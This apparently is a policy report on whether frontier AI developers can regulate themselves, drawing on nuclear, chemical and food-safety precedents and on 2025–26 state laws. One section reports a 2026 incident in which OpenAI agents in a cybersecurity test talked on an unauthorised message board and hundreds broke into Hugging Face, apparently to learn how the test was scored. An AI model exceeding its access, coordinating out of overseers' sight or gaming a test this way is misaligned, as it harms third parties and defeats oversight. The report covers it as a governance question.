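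Developers' conduct is also hard to see. A customer can try a released model, but training and internal testing happen in private. According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. INPO's engineers could walk around a competitor's control room because utilities in different regions had few secrets from each other. An OpenAI engineer could hardly get the same access at Anthropic. Accredited auditors could solve this if members had to admit them and could not choose what they saw. Even then, a model's dangerous capabilities would be harder to measure than a reactor's shutdowns.

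The US government has shown that it can act. In June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive. But the interventions were sudden, and the regular surveillance that helped in Short and Toffel's study is weak. The head of the federal testing centre resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that it had lost influence in struggles within the administration. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", The Straits Times reported. Members of a new authority could reasonably doubt that anyone would step in if it failed.

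A developer's interests match the public's more closely for some risks than for others. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses its most valuable property, so it has good reason to protect them. It has less reason to prevent its model from helping a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the victims would be people who never dealt with the company. Responsible Care reduced accidents but not emissions, and by analogy the Standards Authority should do better on security than on misuse. This is only an inference from the chemical industry, but it suggests that outside checks would matter most for misuse.

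### Did the Hugging Face break-in create a shared fate?

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. METR investigated and published its findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

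The break-in did bring the companies closer together, and 李 lists it among the events that made the Standards Authority more urgent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. The idea for the authority, however, goes back to Hassabis's essay and the administration's failure to act on it, not to the break-in. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's call.

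After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators expected the consequences to fall on all of them equally. That has not happened here. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's rivals can present themselves as the safer choice. This was harder for a nuclear utility, because its customers had no other supplier and most people saw its reactors as the same as all the others. Some companies also seem to fear regulation more than a rival's accident. Huang called the warnings of catastrophe irresponsible and said they were "not grounded on science".

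Developers do share one risk, that a bad enough incident will produce a law binding all of them, and the federal bills now before Congress or in draft make that more likely. So the break-in created a partial shared fate, mainly among companies that already expected to be regulated. An incident that killed people might do more. But Three Mile Island killed nobody directly and still brought every operator into INPO within a year, so the number of deaths alone cannot explain the difference between the two responses.

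### Racing, and the position of local monopolies

Competition is the largest difference between the two industries. When INPO began, an American utility typically had a local monopoly and charged prices set by a state commission. If it closed a reactor for repairs, it lost money but didn't lose customers to a rival. It could often recover the cost of safety improvements through its prices, and it lost nothing by telling other utilities what it had learned. Safer plants also tended to be more profitable, because a plant with fewer emergency shutdowns sells more electricity.

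A developer that delays a model for a month gives its competitors an extra month to get ahead. Hassabis admits that the companies are in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and that progress is outpacing their understanding of the technology. Such competition makes every other condition harder to meet, because members have more to gain by cheating, more to hide from inspectors, and more reason to want rules that slow down their competitors.

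Competition does not always make self-regulation fail. After some states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that had to compete. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety did not get worse, and on some measures improved. But these companies ran existing reactors and lost revenue for every hour a reactor was shut down. They did not gain a lead by being first to run a new, less tested kind of reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also still regulated them.

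There is a good argument that racing makes an industry body more useful. If each company would prefer to slow down but fears being the only one, a joint commitment lets them slow down together. Anthropic cited this sort of concern when it dropped its promise to pause. For this to work, the Standards Authority needs two things it does not yet have: a way to verify that the others have slowed down, and the membership of every company able to catch up. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could also raise antitrust problems, which is another reason to want a government supervisor.

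### Who would benefit from the authority

Supporters think an industry body is the best available option. City Journal published the claim that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures. David Sacks, who used to run White House AI policy and usually opposes regulation, said the Hassabis proposal had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. An industry-funded body can also pay for the computing power and scarce experts that testing requires. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that this administration will accept. Most of these endorsements were for a body with a federal overseer, so they do not necessarily apply to a body without one.

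The sharpest criticism has come from a competitor, Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked who gets to write the rules. Cohere scored lowest in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, so it may have its own reasons to dislike common standards. Still, three founders that define "frontier", write the tests and accredit the auditors could make entry expensive for everyone else. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also worries about entrenching a few incumbents, and would accept self-regulatory organisations only as one part of a larger system.

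Other critics object mainly to the body being voluntary. Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for Hassabis's plan but wanted a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but argues that government must ultimately set them. Not all of the founders disagree with these critics. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Anthropic wants an agency that can block releases, and Amodei would model it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft.

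Hassabis's original plan addressed Bengio's objection because the review was supposed to become a condition of selling in the United States. Only a government can impose that condition, so it was lost when the federal overseer was dropped from the plan. Insurers and large customers could replace some of that pressure by refusing to deal with developers that are not members, much as the nuclear operators' insurer did, which would give the authority a real penalty. That might still not be enough to sway a wealthy developer with a lead to protect, since Philadelphia Electric had the same insurance arrangements and ignored INPO until the NRC closed its plant.

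## Voluntary programmes as clubs

If insurers and large customers dealt only with members of an industry body, firms would have a reason to pay for membership. Researchers use club theory to study what a firm gains by belonging to a voluntary programme, such as this access, and whether the gain is large enough to make the firm keep the programme's rules.

### From golf courses to good names

The theory goes back to a 1965 article by the economist James Buchanan about what economists call club goods. Many people can use a club good at once, but its owner can exclude anyone who has not paid, as with a golf course or a toll bridge. Clean air is not a club good, because nobody can stop people who did not pay for it from breathing it.

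*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the idea to programmes whose members promise to do more for the environment than the law requires. Where a golf club charges its members a fee to play, a voluntary programme mainly requires them to meet its standards, which benefits the public, and in return lets them share in its good name. Only members can use the name, and one member's use does not leave less of it for the others.

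A firm could make the same promise alone, but outsiders can rarely see what it does, and they know it can change its mind. A programme's rules are usually harder to change than one firm's policy.

Such a programme can fail because too few firms join. Strict standards make the programme's name more valuable but deter firms that would find them expensive to meet. Lenient standards attract more members but require less of each. If every firm in an industry belongs, customers can no longer use membership to identify the better firms.

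A programme can also fail because its members shirk, joining without meeting its standards. Potoski and Prakash list three defences, which they call "swords": outside audits, publishing information about members, and punishing those that break the rules. If standards are strict but these defences are missing, firms are tempted to claim membership without doing the work. If standards are lenient and enforcement is strong, firms comply with rules that require little of them.

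### A worked example

Suppose meeting a programme's standard would cost a developer $40 million (*c*) and membership is worth $60 million (*b*). If the developer joins but doesn't meet the standard, there is a 30% chance (*d* = 0.3) that someone exposes this and the developer loses the $60 million.

The developer earns nothing if it stays out. If it joins and complies, it earns *b* − *c*, or 20, so joining is worthwhile. If it joins and shirks, it earns (1 − *d*) × *b*, or 42, on average. It therefore joins and shirks, because shirking saves it 40 and loses it an expected 18. In general, a member shirks when *c* is greater than *d* × *b*.

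| Change | Gain from complying | Gain from shirking | Price of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 42 | |
| Raise *d* from 0.3 to 0.7 | 20 | 18 | Someone pays for audits, and members let auditors in |
| Raise *b* from 60 to 140 | 100 | 98 | Customers, insurers or governments give members more |
| Lower *c* from 40 to 15 | 45 | 42 | The public gets a weaker standard |

Each of the three changes is just enough to make complying the better choice. Complying becomes better when the chance of exposure exceeds two thirds, the benefit exceeds about 133, or the cost falls below 18.

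Audit fees can drive away honest firms. If each member must pay 15 for its audit, a developer that complies still gains 5 by joining. If the fee is 25, it would lose 5, so it stays out. A programme could instead leave *d* at 0.3 and fine the shirkers it catches. A fine of 80, on top of the lost benefit, would cut the gain from shirking to 18. But Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that fines could raise antitrust concerns and that a firm can escape punishment by leaving.

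Raising the benefit of membership is hard too. A government can reward members by inspecting them less, as seems to have happened in 33/50, a voluntary programme on toxic chemicals run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Potoski and Prakash cite a study in which inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms. Fewer inspections make membership more attractive but also lower the chance of catching members that shirk. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, found that the agency's programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members, probably because an agency asks more of a firm before granting a larger reward.

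Making membership less demanding does not always harm the public, because a weak standard with a thousand members may prevent more pollution in total than a strict one with ten. This is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where one careless developer could do most of the damage.

### Who joins a programme that does not check

The cost of meeting the standard does not deter a firm that intends to shirk, because the firm will not pay it. Suppose a careless developer would have to spend 100 to comply. It would lose 40 by joining and complying, but would gain 42, the same as any other firm, by joining and shirking. Weak enforcement therefore attracts firms that are far from meeting the standard and lets existing members slacken.

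This would help explain why dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Lenox suggests they wanted protection, since a firm facing a lawsuit can point to its membership as evidence that it took care.

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for the same pattern in programmes run by four trade associations. Some attracted environmental leaders and others attracted laggards. Laggards have the most room to improve, and as Potoski and Prakash note, a programme that made them improve could do more good than one that only certified firms that were already clean. But Lenox concludes that programmes without explicit penalties tend to lack a way to make laggards improve.

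### The evidence from ISO 14001

The best-studied club is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. By 2010 it covered 250,000 facilities in 155 countries. To get a certificate, a facility must review its environmental practices, plan how to improve them, decide who is responsible and set up a way to correct problems. The standard sets no limits on pollution. Auditors check certified facilities every year, but the programme has no apparent means of punishing a member that falls short.

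In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified facilities complied better with the law. They studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After controlling for past compliance, inspections, size and the kinds of facility that choose to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

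Most of that estimate comes from the adjustments. It relies in part on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. The result held up under several other statistical methods, so there is probably some effect, but its size is uncertain. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others.

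Nemati, Zheng and Hu found narrower benefits in a later study of American makers of transport equipment, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites that released the most, and it did not reduce off-site releases.

Potoski and Prakash think the annual audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. This is plausible but unproven, since the two programmes differed in other ways. ISO 14001 also had an audience that valued membership. The American car industry requires many of its suppliers to be certified. All nine environmental regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed took certification as a sign of some commitment, and one called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programmes of its type.

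### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

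Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well the companies had kept their eight commitments. They turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

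The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company could have kept the others without publishing any proof. It might also have good reasons to say little about how it protects its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they did not make models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since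 companies may have done the same things without them.

In the terms of the worked example, the chance of exposure was low because nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments. A company could also keep its costs low, because "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" could mean almost anything. The benefit was mainly the Biden administration's approval, and perhaps a weaker case for legislation. When that administration left office in January 2025, the audience that had cared most about membership was gone, although nobody withdrew the commitments.

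### Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a signatory has published its safety framework. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen signatories but only two, Magic and NVIDIA, of the four that joined later.

The eight signatories with no published framework were therefore almost certain to be exposed, yet all of them kept whatever benefit membership gave them. The worked example assumes that a shirker loses this benefit once exposed, but in Seoul no one was responsible for withdrawing it. Better detection alone achieves little in such a programme.

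The Seoul commitments also let each member write its own standard, so a customer can tell from a company's signature that it should have a framework, but not whether the framework is strict. It is harder still to see whether the company follows it. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the institute's work on independent reviews that would check this. The White House accord of 2026 goes a little further, since its signatories are due, according to LaCasse, to have independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027, but it is not known what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

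The Frontier Model Forum is closer to an ordinary club. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members exchange information about risks, and it publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Because the members are competitors with the same expertise, they are better able than the public to notice when one of them shirks.

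Forum members averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' study, against 41% for the other ten companies. All six members had also signed the White House commitments in the first round, and Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 37%. The data therefore can't separate the effect of belonging to the Forum from that of being a large developer that took an early interest in safety. Amazon and Meta had also belonged for only about seven months by the study's evidence cutoff.

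There is no public report of a company being expelled from the Forum or from either set of commitments. Expelling a member would be awkward for the Forum because a trade association needs its members' support. Nash observes that an association risks alienating firms when it starts to regulate them, and that firms can get much of the benefit of its lobbying without being members.

Clubs seem to enforce their rules more strictly when outsiders rely on them to judge members. *Regulation by Reputation*, a study of 224 clubs through which charities and other nonprofits vouch for their own conduct, found stricter monitoring and sanctions in clubs that focused on fund-raising or offered certification. Donors want to know which charities to trust, and businesses buying AI models might want similar assurance about developers. However, no large buyer is publicly known to require its supplier to belong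 to the Forum or to have signed the Seoul commitments.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest set of promises barely counts as a club. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, held further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier", and for humans to remain accountable.

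Accounts differ on whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon only as participants who contributed, and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

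The foundation's description is probably the better guide, since it published the text. If that description is right, companies have no membership to gain or lose, and a developer that stayed away can endorse the principles as easily as one that helped write them. The closest thing to an exclusive benefit was an invitation to a reception at Buckingham Palace. The principles may still influence what people expect of developers, but club theory gives no reason to expect companies to bear large costs to follow them.

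### When the whole industry benefits

Club theory assumes that only members get a programme's benefits. But much of what AI companies gain from voluntary commitments may go to the whole industry. If the commitments persuade legislators to put off regulation, developers that never signed avoid it too. Lenox calls the chemical industry's version of this a "reputation commons", because firms that did nothing still gained when the industry's image improved.

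Suppose that, in the worked example, only 15 of the 60 goes to members alone and the other 45 goes to every developer, as long as enough of them take part. A developer that stays out gets 45. One that joins and complies gets 20, which is 60 minus 40. One that joins and shirks gets 55.5 on average, because it loses only the 15 if exposed. Even if exposure were certain, a shirker would keep 45, more than twice what it would get by complying.

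One reply is that some firms are too important to stay out. If OpenAI believed that the commitments would collapse without it, it would also expect to lose the shared 45 by leaving, and joining would look worthwhile again. Lenox cites theoretical work along these lines. His own research with Andrew King found that enough chemical firms took part to keep Responsible Care going, even though each would have gained by leaving the effort to others. The argument may well apply to frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. But it does not explain why a large developer would comply after joining, since shirking that nobody notices does not make the commitments collapse.

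Customers and investors could also punish firms that stay out of a programme, even if they don't reward those that join. Potoski and Prakash describe this as a possibility in the chemical industry. Such punishment would turn part of the shared benefit into a private one, because only members would escape it. There is little sign of this in frontier AI so far.

The objection is therefore largely right about promises that developers make to governments in the hope of avoiding laws. It is weaker where a particular buyer, insurer or regulator treats members better than other firms, as car makers do with firms certified to ISO 14001. The planned standards authority could create such a benefit if customers insisted on its accredited audits, but it would also have to be willing to withdraw the benefit from a member that failed one.

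## Laws that require firms to plan

A law can bind companies that stay out of voluntary programmes, even if it lets them write their own rules. Management-based regulation requires firms to study a risk and plan how to manage it, without prescribing the measures or the result. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind for frontier AI. Governments tried the approach much earlier on food, factories and chemical plants, and most of the evidence comes from those cases.

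### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into three stages, planning, acting and output, and a regulator can intervene at any of them. Prescriptive rules apply to acting, performance-based rules to output, and management-based regulation to planning.

Meat inspection shows why a government might regulate firms at the planning stage. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant must work out where contamination could occur and where in its process it can control the hazard. It then sets its own limit for each of these control points, monitors it, and decides in advance what to do if something goes wrong.

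Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning is the best place to intervene when firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one set of measures to suit them all, and the regulator also cannot measure the result cheaply. Food processing meets both conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two juice makers use the same ingredients, technique and building. Fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results come back.

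Frontier AI meets the second condition, since nobody can routinely measure how close a model has come to causing a catastrophe. It meets the first only in part, because a handful of companies build fairly similar models, whereas the federal rule on chemical accidents covers more than 15,000 facilities. The better argument for letting each developer choose its own measures is that the technology changes faster than statutes can. That argument would weaken if AI development slowed down.

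### Whether the firm must follow its plan

Some laws require only a plan, while others also require the firm to carry it out. To decide which kind of law is needed, Coglianese and Lazer compare a firm's planning costs with its expected gain from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan without a law if planning costs less than that. Once it has a plan, it will carry out the profitable parts.

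| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | A plan |
| Yes | No | That the firm carries out its plan |
| No | No | Both |

The situation in the last row is probably the most common. Food safety is an example. Investigators can rarely trace an illness to one plant, so each plant gains too little from preventing illness.

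Forcing firms to follow their plans can discourage them from looking for problems. If the example also includes a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator then makes the firm fix for $2 million, the expected gain of $100,000 becomes an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of planning. The firm would then rather not look. The developer in the running example likewise has a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to show that its model gives novices real help, because such a result could delay the release. A regulator that enforces plans also needs to be able to judge how hard the firm looked for problems.

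Laws also differ in when an official sees the plan. The regulator can approve it in advance, keep it on file, or read it during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the FDA, which had less money for the job, checked them afterwards. Advance approval would be easier to staff for a few AI developers than for thousands of fish processors, but the reviewers would need rare expertise. The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but most could tell only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good.

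### Evidence from factories and meat plants

Massachusetts has one of the best-known laws that require only a plan. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must study that use and look for ways to reduce it. A state-authorised planner certifies each plan, but the plans stay confidential and firms need not carry them out. The state reported a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and credited the law with at least part of it. That figure alone is weak evidence that the law worked, because toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including some without a comparable law.

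In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied laws in fourteen states that required factories to plan for pollution prevention. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared the change in toxic releases at plants under these laws with the change at plants elsewhere. The laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, but the effect lasted only about six years. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements by then.

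The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants have to report their releases only if they use more than a set amount of a chemical, so a plant that drops just below that amount disappears from the data. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that such plants could explain up to 40% of the decline Massachusetts reported.

The evidence on meat is weaker. The USDA tested meat for *Salmonella* before and after it introduced HACCP, and found that contamination fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer point out that such comparisons do not control for anything else that changed. The USDA also set limits on *Salmonella* as part of the same reform, so plants may have improved because of the limits, the planning or both. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites later work by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses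 after HACCP requirements took effect.

Many of the plans were poor. The USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44. Of those 44 plants, 42 had not fully analysed their hazards, the task for which the law relies most on the firm's own knowledge. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. Still, if contamination fell while most plans were incomplete, the limits on *Salmonella* probably account for a good share of the decline.

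### What a developer saves by planning

Planning laws can reduce pollution even if they don't force firms to carry out their plans, because waste costs money. A factory that studies its chemical use may find it is buying more than it needs. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of Massachusetts facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, although no law required it.

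An AI developer that studies how its model could help someone make a pathogen is unlikely to find a way to save money, and more likely to find a reason to spend it or delay a release. Some safety work is profitable, such as protecting model weights from theft or making a model follow instructions more reliably. A developer might also discover a danger that would otherwise have led to a ruinous lawsuit. But a law that required only a plan would probably do least to reduce misuse. For that risk, the law has to require developers to act on what they find, and someone has to check that they do, because firms may otherwise write plans that change nothing.

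### Leashes, not guardrails

Coglianese and Crum make the most developed case for applying this approach to AI. They think the "guardrails" that politicians often call for are the wrong model for a technology that has so many uses and keeps acquiring new ones, because guardrails on a road keep every car on a fixed course. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. If a regulator bans developers from using data on race, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race.

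"Leashes, Not Guardrails", a 2025 paper by Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, argues for requiring firms to document what their AI is for, identify how it could fail, test it, and monitor it after release. It compares this approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as someone is holding the other end. The paper gives the example of an autonomous test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. It suggests that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

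A regulator would mainly have to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to require a plan, what the firm must do to manage them, and how closely people inside the firm must oversee them. It should demand more when a system could do more harm or has caused trouble before. That could mean more frequent monitoring, more published test results, or official approval of the firm's plan. The regulator does not need to know as much about each system as the firm does, but it does need to recognise a bad plan, which the meat inspectors often could not do.

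Much of Coglianese and Crum's argument concerns AI in general, from film recommendations to cancer screening. These uses differ from one another far more than the models of three or four leading developers do, so their point about variety is weaker for frontier AI than their point about change. Their leash metaphor is also awkward because the company holds the leash. The public is safe only if the company maintains control of its AI, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to relax that control. Coglianese and Crum do also accept some fixed rules. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

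### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

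A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and its safeguards for models that reach them;
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
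- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to safety incidents;
- the risks of using its own models inside the company.

The rule in the running example would fall under the first of these, and the developer would still decide what counts as "real help". The developer could also change the rule if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Apparently, it could therefore release a model under a weaker rule before the public learned of the change.

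A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

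Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so developers probably would not have to report a similar incident.

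SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of protected employees. The criticism is fair, because an engineer on another team may be the first to notice a missing test result. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for large developers.

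### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original used the cost of computing power to decide which developers it covered. The amendments replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

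The most important difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It can write regulations under the Act, and developers will fund the office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the department may consider further reporting and publication requirements. New York can therefore ask for more information without passing another law. Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill.

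Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. From 2028, the Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and must describe each way the developer has departed from the Act. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends the report to the state.

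| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Must large developers follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

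Leading developers offer their models nationwide, so they will have to comply with all three states' laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the result a de facto national standard. New York's deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's audit will in practice apply to most of the industry. But the Illinois audit, like the audits Google proposed, checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

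### "Trust but verify"

The main defence of these laws is that governments do not yet know enough to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence by having developers design their own precautions and disclose what they find, while the government checks what they say. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

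Some people who are usually wary of regulation support this defence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie report is less independent of the law than it may look. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the 2025 report that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

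So far California has relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives the state summaries and incident reports but does not set up routine inspections of a developer's tests. If a company chose an easy test and honestly reported that its model passed, the Office of Emergency Services would have little to compare the result with. Reports from employees could help, but only if the employees who know about the problem are protected. Singer and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it hears about enough of the serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

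They also stress that much depends on decisions the state has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritize. The level of detail is especially hard to settle. If the state accepts vague frameworks, its lawyers will struggle to prove that anyone broke one, but dictating the contents closely would remove the flexibility that justified leaving the job to developers. For seafood, the FDA kept the binding rule general and published detailed guidance that firms could depart from if they showed that their own method was as safe. California could do the same for thresholds and tests, although companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory.

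### No minimum level of safety

A common objection is that these laws let a company set a low standard and then comply with it. This is true of SB 53, which does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could decide that "real help" means a complete set of working instructions for a weapon, choose a weak safeguard, and still follow its framework fully.

This objection is less convincing against management-based regulation in general. The USDA required each meat plant to have a plan and also limited *Salmonella*, so a plant could fail for contaminated meat even if its plan was in order. An AI law could likewise let developers design most of their precautions but require every model to pass a few common tests. Choosing those tests would be difficult because experts still disagree about how to measure how much a model helps a novice, whereas *Salmonella* can be counted in a laboratory.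 That disagreement was a good reason not to write a detailed standard into SB 53 in 2025, but it is a weaker reason for having no minimum at all, because a state could at least require a competent outside test before release and forbid a company to ignore a clearly dangerous result.

California now seems to favor safety standards set by the state. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, propose that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards. They would also require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, and allow the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor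 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

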